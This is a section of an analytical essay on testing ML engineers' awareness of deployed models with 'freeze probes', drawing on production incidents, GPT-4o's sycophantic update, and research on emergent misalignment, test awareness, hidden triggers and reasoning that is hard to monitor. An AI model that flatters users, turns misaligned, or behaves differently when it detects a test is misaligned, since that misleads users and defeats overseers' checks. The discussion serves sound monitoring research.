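| **27 August** | Sonnet 4, Claude API | Change | Change |
| | Opus 4.1, Claude API | Change | Change |
| | Haiku 3.5, Claude API | Change | No change |
| | Opus 4.1, Bedrock | No change | No change |
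| **31 August** | Sonnet 4, Claude API | Change | Change |
| | Haiku 3.5, Claude API | Change | No change |
| | Opus 4.1, Claude API | No change | Change |
| | Haiku 3.5, Bedrock | No change | No change |

The engineer caught three of the six changes (H = 0.5) and raised one false alarm in six (F = 0.17). SACRI's formula gives an A' of about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The individual answers are more informative than the score. The engineer noticed the problem with Sonnet 4 only after it had grown, and never noticed the fault in Haiku 3.5. The false alarm about Opus 4.1 came from out-of-date knowledge. That model did have a fault that week, but the fault had ended three days before the freeze.

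With only 12 queries, the score is very uncertain. One different answer could have moved A' as low as 0.65 or as high as 0.88. Someone who answered "change" to four of the 12 queries at random would have a 27% chance of doing at least as well. With three times as many queries and the same rates of hits and false alarms, that chance would fall to about 4%. But that would require 18 separate changes to ask about, and the three faults don't provide that many. Even the six used here overlap, since an engineer who doesn't know about the fault in Haiku 3.5 loses two marks.

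Watching a replay may also lower scores. Endsley and Rodgers compared the air traffic controllers who watched their recordings with trainees who had controlled simulated traffic in an earlier study. The trainees gave the correct heading 82% of the time and the correct altitude 73% of the time. The controllers, who were more experienced but only watching, gave the correct heading 48% of the time and the correct altitude 60% of the time. The two studies used different traffic, so watching may not explain the whole difference. Replay scores are still safer for comparing engineers who saw the same recording than for estimating how much any of them would know at work.

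### Marking the same answers in August

Nobody could have marked these answers correctly while the faults were live. On 29 August, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.1 had given worse responses between 25 and 28 August and that the company was correcting the same problem in Opus 4 (notice reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, 2025, by the outage tracker IsDown). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of incident updates, first describes the faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on 9 September and adds Opus 3 on 12 September.

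If the designer had marked the 12 answers on 31 August using only the public notices, the answer key would have contained one change, to Opus 4.1 on 27 August. The invented engineer would have scored nine instead of eight. An engineer who knew about all three faults would have scored only seven, because the designer would have marked five correct reports of a change as false alarms. An engineer who knew only about the change in the notice would have scored 12.

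Sealed answers would have prevented this, because the designer could have marked them after the postmortem came out. The wait is sometimes shorter. In November 2025, Anthropic released a fix for a fault affecting a small fraction of Haiku 4.5's responses less than 20 hours after the fault began, according to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025).

### What a query bank written in July would have asked

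Sealed answers don't help if none of the queries cover the fault. A designer working in July would probably have written queries about live versions, traffic, response times, error rates and evaluation scores. On 10 August, an engineer could have answered all of these correctly without knowing that anything was wrong with Sonnet 4. The designer is unlikely to have thought of asking whether requests were going to servers set up for a feature that customers did not yet have.

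The compiler bug would have been even harder to anticipate. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August because its engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem. The bug then appeared only under certain conditions, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear.

Queries about recent changes would have been more useful. A designer could have written "Which changes to the servers have gone live in the past three days?" in July, without knowing about the fault. On 27 August, the correct answer would have included the wrong setting and the new code, and on 31 August it would have included the load-balancing change. Such a query tests whether the engineer knows what might have caused a problem, but not whether they know there is one.

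A designer could also ask whether quality has changed on any platform since last week. This general question covers every fault, but the correct answer is "yes" at all three freezes, so an engineer who always says "yes" would get full marks. The test needs some freezes where the answer is "no".

Even finding such dates requires deciding which changes to count. The routing fault reached Bedrock on about 12 August but affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. On Vertex AI, it affected fewer than four requests in a million. If changes this small count, the answer will nearly always be "yes". Otherwise, the answer for 24 August is "no", although Sonnet 4 had been faulty on the Claude API since 5 August. A better question would be whether quality has changed since a fixed date, such as 1 August, when the team believed everything was working.

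An engineer might also say "yes" only because users are complaining. The programmer Willison (2025) points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a team working on nothing else for a week found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team did find several smaller problems, including a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer. Even after that investigation, a designer could reasonably have marked either "yes" or "no" as correct.

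On 10 August, the engineer might have had no way to know about the problem. Suppose Sonnet 4 succeeded on 80% of correctly routed requests and 60% of those sent to the wrong servers. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower its overall success rate by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% level, Anthropic would have had to grade about a million responses from before the change and another million from after it. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, around 2,600 from each period would have been enough.

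A chart of how many ordinary requests were reaching the long-context servers could have shown the fault on the first day, without anyone grading a response, if somebody had thought to make one. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch faults of this kind.

The general query is therefore worth including on 27 and 31 August, when an attentive engineer had some chance of answering it. It should come with a request for details, such as which model has changed and what the evidence is.

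### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 describes three changes that the company made deliberately. Its engineers could therefore have known about all three and still not known what harm the changes were doing.

Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change, but reversed it on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. The engineers would have correctly answered a Level 1 query about the default setting, but they had misjudged how much the slightly worse results would matter to users.

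The bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Their daily use of the product may have falsely reassured them, since what they saw differed from what customers saw.

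The system prompt's new limit on reply length took effect on 16 April, after several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and removed the limit on 20 April. Again, an engineer who knew the prompt's exact wording and every test result to date could still have been wrong about the limit's effect.

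These dates also allow a freeze with no known fault, on 13 April, when none of the three changes was active. An engineer who reported one of these problems that day would have been wrong. Users were probably still complaining, so this freeze would be a good test of whether engineers rely on complaints alone.

### What testers noticed about GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the people deciding whether to release an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, had conflicting evidence. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

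Before the release, most measurements looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but released it because the results from users were positive. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later called the release the wrong decision.

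The user trial was a poor check for this fault because people often like being agreed with. The update had also been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes made the model more agreeable. OpenAI then treated users' approval as evidence that there was no problem, although training on that approval had helped to cause it.

If a designer had given the testers a freeze probe just before the release, the testers could have correctly reported the results of the evaluations and the user trial. Asked how the new version's behaviour differed from the old one's, some would have mentioned its tone. If the designer had taken the correct answers from the evaluations, these testers would have lost marks for a partly correct answer. Multiple-choice answers might have left them no way to express a vague doubt.

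The testers had noticed a difference without understanding what it meant, which is Level 1 awareness without Level 2. Readers can easily give them too much credit in hindsight, because the testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI could learn how reliable their impressions are by recording them before every release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

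### Awareness, instruments and action

These incidents went wrong for three reasons that call for different remedies:

- **Lack of awareness:** the information was available, but the person did not notice it, understand it or see where it would lead.
- **Lack of instruments:** no display, log or evaluation available to the person would have revealed the problem.
- **Failure to act:** the person knew enough to respond but did nothing or made the wrong decision.

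Endsley's classification of errors separates information that people failed to monitor from information that was unavailable. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study of 33 incidents involving air traffic controllers. About half of the Level 1 errors were failures to monitor available information, while 18% occurred because the information was missing. For 12 of the replayed errors, investigators had recorded whether the original controller was aware of the problem. Eight were not. The other four knew that two aircraft were getting too close but could not prevent it, so a freeze probe would have found nothing wrong with their awareness.

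Before 29 August, engineers missed the routing fault mainly because their monitoring tools were inadequate. After that date, lack of awareness played a larger part. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, and says it still had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. In the GPT-4o release, OpenAI lacked a relevant evaluation and also overruled its testers.

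A freeze probe detects that someone does not know something, but a wrong answer given with the screens off could come from either lack of awareness or lack of instruments. A second round with the screens on helps to separate them:

| Reason | Screens off | Screens on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lack of awareness** | Wrong | Right | Failing to connect the complaints of 29 August with load balancing |
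| **Lack of instruments** | Wrong | Wrong | Not knowing about the routing fault on 10 August |
| **Failure to act** | Right | Right | Releasing the GPT-4o update despite the testers' doubts |

If several competent engineers all answer wrongly with the screens on, the instruments are probably at fault. The replays of air traffic errors allowed a similar check, because four controllers watched each one. In only four of the 14 replays, at least one controller identified the pair of aircraft involved two minutes before the error. In eight, at least one controller still missed it when the error happened. Endsley and Rodgers concluded that many of these situations would have been hard for other trained controllers too, although watching passively may have made them harder.

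Instruments are probably to blame less often than these examples suggest. Companies are more likely to publish postmortems about faults that were hard to find than about a chart that someone forgot to check for an afternoon. An ordinary team's incident records would better show how often a freeze probe would have found the problem.

The answers to the probes don't show whether an engineer would fail to act, so the designer has to record what engineers do after the freeze, or ask what they intend to do and why. An engineer who knows about a fault and does nothing may lack the authority to release a fix, or may have good reason to wait.

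## Where the assumption of a bounded, observable system fails

In the published incidents, engineers found every fault before anyone could have written a query about it. A freeze probe can only include questions about faults that someone has already thought of, and this limits tests of ML engineers more than tests of pilots or plant operators, for three reasons. First, the list of things worth asking about is endless. Second, a company can record every number inside its model without knowing what most of them mean. Third, a model's behaviour depends on the input it receives, so unlike an aircraft's altitude, it has no single value at the moment of the freeze.

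These three problems, easily grouped together as complexity, need different remedies. For example, a longer list of queries does not help explain the numbers inside a model.

### More slices than anyone can list

Suppose the bank describes each request to its chat assistant by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the message is long, whether it is in Portuguese and whether it mentions a fee. If every slice fixes all 20, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, slices. If a slice can leave some attributes open, as "long messages in Portuguese" does, each attribute can be yes, no or open, and there are about 3.5 billion slices (3²⁰). At a million requests a day, each fully specified slice would receive less than one request a day on average.

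A designer who considers only pairs of attributes has 760 slices to examine, and one who considers groups of three has 9,120. Numbers this large are not a problem in themselves, because many slices behave much like their neighbours. The nuclear experts reduced thousands of readings to 35 parameters, but they knew how the plant worked and therefore which readings a disturbance would change.

A bigger problem is that the 20 attributes are only a guess at what matters. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that large generative models accept input on any subject, so their developers may not know about a behaviour until someone supplies the input that brings it out. One of their examples is the video game AI Dungeon, which used a version of the language model GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that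 made the model discuss any topic. A designer who listed slices for that game would probably have included only fantasy topics.

### Behaviours that nobody trained for

Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can add behaviours that nobody intended. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models also began to give toxic and harmful responses to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

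The researchers could easily have missed the misalignment. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of them calls the discovery very lucky. The final version of one question that revealed the problem gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced side effects of this kind. They trained a model on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 generated documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The model began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

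Hahm and colleagues repeated this with two other characters and a second model. The untargeted behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to reveal it. It did not appear after either stage of training alone. In one case, fine-tuning a model to show an interest in quantum mechanics led it to state that its goal was to subjugate humanity.

The effect depended on exactly which behaviour the model was fine-tuned on. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on a similar behaviour instead, such as an interest in chemistry, the untargeted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. A team could therefore fine-tune a model several times without triggering the untargeted behaviour, then unexpectedly trigger it the next time.

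The cause can also be hard to trace. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document described both the style and the whisky.

The researchers designed the documents to create such links, so these experiments show that the links can form, but not how often they form by accident. Each zero result comes from 100 responses to ten questions, so by the rule of three the true rate on those questions could be as high as about 3%.

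The difficulty for a freeze probe is timing. Before the fine-tuning, an engineer who said that the model did not discourage friendships would have been right, but a designer would have had no reason to ask. Nobody would have known the answer to a Level 3 query about what the fine-tuning would change until somebody tried it.

### Whether experts expected it

Surprising results often look obvious afterwards. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that a number of people on Twitter said they had expected this one. It quotes a reply from Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the discovery, who said that before publishing the results, his team had surveyed researchers who did not know them and had not expected them. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that it was "a little survey". He was not aware of any theory that had predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent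 Misalignment*, by another group, says the survey showed that the result was highly unexpected.

All three accounts describe the same small survey, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than one. The team also asked about a result it had already found surprising, so the survey doesn't measure how well experts usually predict the effects of training. But designers of freeze probes rely on experts to tell them what to ask, and the survey shows that experts can overlook a whole category of behaviour.

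### What observability means in engineering

In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs over a period of time. For example, the state of a trolley rolling along a track at constant speed consists of its position and speed. If a sensor measures its position as 10 metres and then, a second later, as 13 metres, the trolley must be moving at 3 metres per second, so both parts of the state are known. If the sensor measured only speed, the system would not be observable, because no number of readings would be enough to work out the trolley's position.

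In a system that follows fixed linear rules, the state changes according to x(t + 1) = Ax(t) and the sensors measure y(t) = Cx(t). Such a system is observable when the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ together contain n independent rows, where n is the number of state variables. For the trolley, n is 2. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, while the speed sensor gives (0, 1) twice.

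Nuclear operators depend on the same principle. They can't look into the reactor core, but they can infer its condition from pressures, temperatures and water levels because engineers know the physics that connects these measurements to the state of the core.

A company that runs its own model can log every weight and every activation (a number the model computes on the way from an input to an output), so it does not need to infer the internal state. But it has no equivalent of the physics that engineers use to predict a physical system's behavior from its state. Nobody can calculate from the weights that the model will discourage friendships after fine-tuning on rubber-duck science lessons.

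A company that rents a model from its developer usually sees only the outputs, so it also has an observability problem in the strict sense. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the original model and the one trained on the Ducky documents both scored 0% on the tested behaviours, so nobody could have used those scores to distinguish them. But the same fine-tuning later produced very different results in the two models.

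Monitorability is a related idea that suits freeze probes better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An answer key needs this kind of judgement as well as measurements. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

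### How much researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside a model mean. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components people can interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that full understanding has proved difficult, and that the team now gives more weight to work likely to improve AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

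Lindsey also worries that models' outputs may become less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to check. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

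*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstruction is better when the description contains more of the relevant information, but the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so a fluent description may still be wrong.

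Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had sometimes identified a test without mentioning it. This matters because a model may act differently when it is being tested. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron is a small computing unit in the model, and its poles are its positive and negative responses. In 2023, by contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis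 and says the estimate depends on what counts as a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Even a list of what every neuron does would not supply the correct answers for a freeze-probe test. An engineer could know that a particular neuron responds to mentions of the Titanic without knowing how often the bank's assistant misstates a fee. To find out, someone would have to work out how large numbers of neurons act together, or run the model and count its mistakes. For now, interpretability tools are more useful for deciding which responses people should check than for grading an engineer's answers.

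### Why behaviour has no single value

When a plant simulator freezes, each parameter has one value. If each of SACRI's 35 parameters can be rising, steady or falling, the plant has 3³⁵ (about 50 quadrillion) possible combinations. That is far more than the million slices of the bank's assistant, but the plant is in only one combination at a time, so 35 answers describe it.

The assistant has a separate error rate for every slice of inputs at the same time, such as long Portuguese messages about fees and short English messages about lost cards, whether or not anyone is sending them today. Its behaviour is therefore a function, f(x), which gives the chance of a wrong response for every possible input x. A freeze keeps this function from changing, but the designer still can't observe all of it, because they can run a copy of the model on any particular input but not on every input.

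A dashboard usually shows the average of this function over current traffic:

average error rate = Σ P(x) f(x),

where P(x) is the share of requests that have input x. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of short messages and 10% of long ones wrong. If a tenth of messages are long, the average is 1.9%. If their share doubles, the average rises to 2.8%, although the model has not changed.

The average can also hide a real change in the model, as with the assistant whose accuracy fell in Portuguese but rose overall.

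Some of this difficulty concerns the engineer's mental model rather than situation awareness. A pilot does not need to keep track of how the aircraft would respond to every possible gust, because training gives them lasting knowledge of how it flies. Similarly, f(x) does not change while a model's weights and settings stay the same, so an engineer can learn its general shape over several months.

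That knowledge can go out of date when anything changes. Cursor's coding model can receive new weights every five hours, and even a new system prompt may have unexpected effects. In one experiment by Hahm and colleagues, an instruction to show the targeted behaviour produced the untargeted one in 45% to 56% of responses, without any fine-tuning. Nothing in the prompts was related to the untargeted behaviour.

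Attempts to correct a model can also make its faults harder to find. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so it appears only with certain inputs. An engineer who tests the model only on other inputs could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

### What a limited query bank can still do

Nuclear plants can also surprise their operators, as the tsunami at Fukushima showed, but freeze probes are still useful there, partly because an unforeseen cause often has a familiar effect. A leak that nobody anticipated will still lower a water level, and an operator who is following the level can notice it.

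Some model faults show up in familiar measurements, such as the falling rate of edits at Cursor. Others barely change overall quality, as with Anthropic's routing fault in its first weeks. A test designer is more likely to catch a fault by asking about a wide range of effects, such as refusals, the length of replies and the number of requests reaching each group of servers, than by trying to list every possible cause.

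An engineer also needs to know only what affects their decisions, and most slices do not. This is a good reason to keep the query bank short for everyday work, but it helps less with new kinds of fault, because nobody can judge the relevance of a behaviour they have not imagined. The crew of the DC-8 that ran out of fuel had lost track of something every pilot knows is important, whereas someone fine-tuning a model to write code had little reason to ask it about humanity before researchers discovered emergent misalignment.

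Gaps in the bank limit what an employer can conclude from a high score. They don't make the test unfair to engineers, since nobody can blame them for missing a behaviour that no one knew about.

They can also distort a comparison between two dashboards. Suppose the queries cover 40% of what engineers need to know, and engineers using each dashboard would give these shares of right answers:

| Dashboard | Topics in the bank (40%) | Topics left out (60%) | All topics |
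|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| **New** | 75% | 35% | 51% |

Engineers using the new dashboard would score 15 percentage points higher on the test, although they would know slightly less overall. This could happen if the dashboard's builders and the query writer worked from the same list. The new charts would then draw attention to the tested topics and away from everything else, much as Endsley's three-dimensional display improved awareness of altitude but not of range and bearing.

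The bank in this example has poor content validity, meaning that its queries cover too little of what a person needs to know for the job. The designer can reduce the risk by asking someone who has seen neither dashboard to write some of the queries, and by taking others from incidents that happened after both were built. Even a short bank can identify the better dashboard if the topics it leaves out do not favour either one.

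### Queries drawn from live traffic

A designer can use real user requests as the queries instead of writing a list of topics. At each freeze, a program picks several requests at random from the past hour, removes anything that identifies the customer and hides the model's responses. The engineer then predicts what the model did with each request. For the bank's assistant, the options could be that it answered, refused, asked for more information or passed the customer to staff. Because the log contains the actual response, the answer key has no sampling error, though someone still has to decide which option the response fits.

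The proportion of right answers estimates how well the engineer can predict the model's responses to current traffic. If the answers are independent, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true proportion and n is the number of queries. The formula doesn't include the number of attributes or slices, so with 200 queries and a true proportion of 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points whether the requests differ in 20 ways or 20,000. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

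An engineer could score well by always choosing the most common response. The designer can compare each engineer's score with the score from that strategy, or include equal numbers of all four responses so that guessing gives only 25%.

These queries also test the engineer's current knowledge and mental model together. To test whether engineers have kept up with a release, the designer can run the old and new versions on the same requests and use only those where the responses differ. If the versions differ on 3% of requests, a random sample of 200 would contain only about six that differ. An engineer who still expects the old behaviour will get most of the selected requests wrong. Because a language model's responses vary between runs, the designer should run each version several times to check that the difference comes from the release.

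### A fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses

Random samples of traffic contain mostly common behaviour, so they are poorly suited to finding rare but severe faults. Suppose one in 100,000 of the bank assistant's responses tells a customer to move their savings to an account controlled by a fraudster. If the assistant sends a million responses a day, about ten of them will give this advice.

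If five engineers each answer 12 queries a week, the bank will collect 3,120 answers a year. The chance that at least one of those queries involves the bad advice is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³¹²⁰, or about 3%. On average, the bank would wait 32 years for the first case. To have a 95% chance of including one, it would need about 300,000 queries, which would take 96 years.

More testing would not remove the underlying problem. An engineer who knows about the fault and can predict every case of it would have an expected score only 0.001 percentage points higher than an equally skilled colleague who doesn't know about it. But the fault could cause most of the harm. If ordinary mistakes occur in 1% of responses and cost $5 each, they average 5 cents per response. If each case of bad advice costs $20,000, the fault averages 20 cents per response, or four-fifths of the total.

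Ganguli and colleagues describe a similar gap between average performance and particular abilities. Language models improve smoothly overall as they get larger, but a single ability can change abruptly because it is only a tiny part of what a model does. In their example, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) solved less than 1% of three-digit additions, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. Someone who followed only average performance would have had no warning of this jump. Likewise, an engineer can predict typical responses well without knowing anything about the exceptions.

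A fault may also occur at random rather than in response to a particular kind of message. The best prediction for each message is then that the assistant will answer normally. If the sample happened to include bad advice, an engineer who made the best prediction would be marked wrong, while a careless guess might be marked right. A better test would ask whether the assistant ever gives such advice and roughly how often.

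For a known type of fault, the designer can sample risky messages more heavily, as Pinterest does when it measures rule-breaking content. Suppose 1% of messages are about moving money and all the bad advice occurs in response to them. The fault rate among those messages is one in 1,000, so a year of queries drawn only from them would include about three cases. But this works only if the designer knows that messages about moving money are risky. If nobody has imagined a fault, the designer can't know which messages to sample for it, which is the same problem as the incomplete list.

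### Sorting the four parts of a model's state

The method works best for the parts of a deployed model that most resemble an aircraft's instruments:

| Part of the state | What a freeze probe can test well | Where the method fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Version and weights** | Which versions are live, and when they changed | Nobody can read the effects of new weights from the numbers |
| **Serving settings and prompts** | What the settings are, and who or what changed them | A known change can have unknown effects |
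| **Incoming traffic** | Volume, timing and the main types of request | A new type of request may not fit the existing categories |
| **Behaviour** | Typical responses, and error rates on slices that the team measures | Random samples miss rare faults, and nobody can write queries about unknown ones |

A version or setting is much like an autothrottle mode, because someone chose it from a limited set and a given server has only one at a time. A designer can therefore use almost all of the aviation method for these parts of the state, provided that the queries cover what has changed and not its eventual effects.

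Traffic is harder to bound because its content is open-ended. Still, the requests have already arrived, so the designer can count or sample them. The designer can also include an "other" category and ask whether it has grown, so that engineers can report new kinds of requests that nobody predicted.

The method covers behaviour least, even though users care about it most. A designer can mark an engineer's answers about fee errors in Portuguese, or predictions of how the assistant responded to typical messages. But the designer can't mark right an engineer's claim that the assistant has no serious unknown faults, and can mark it wrong only after somebody finds one.
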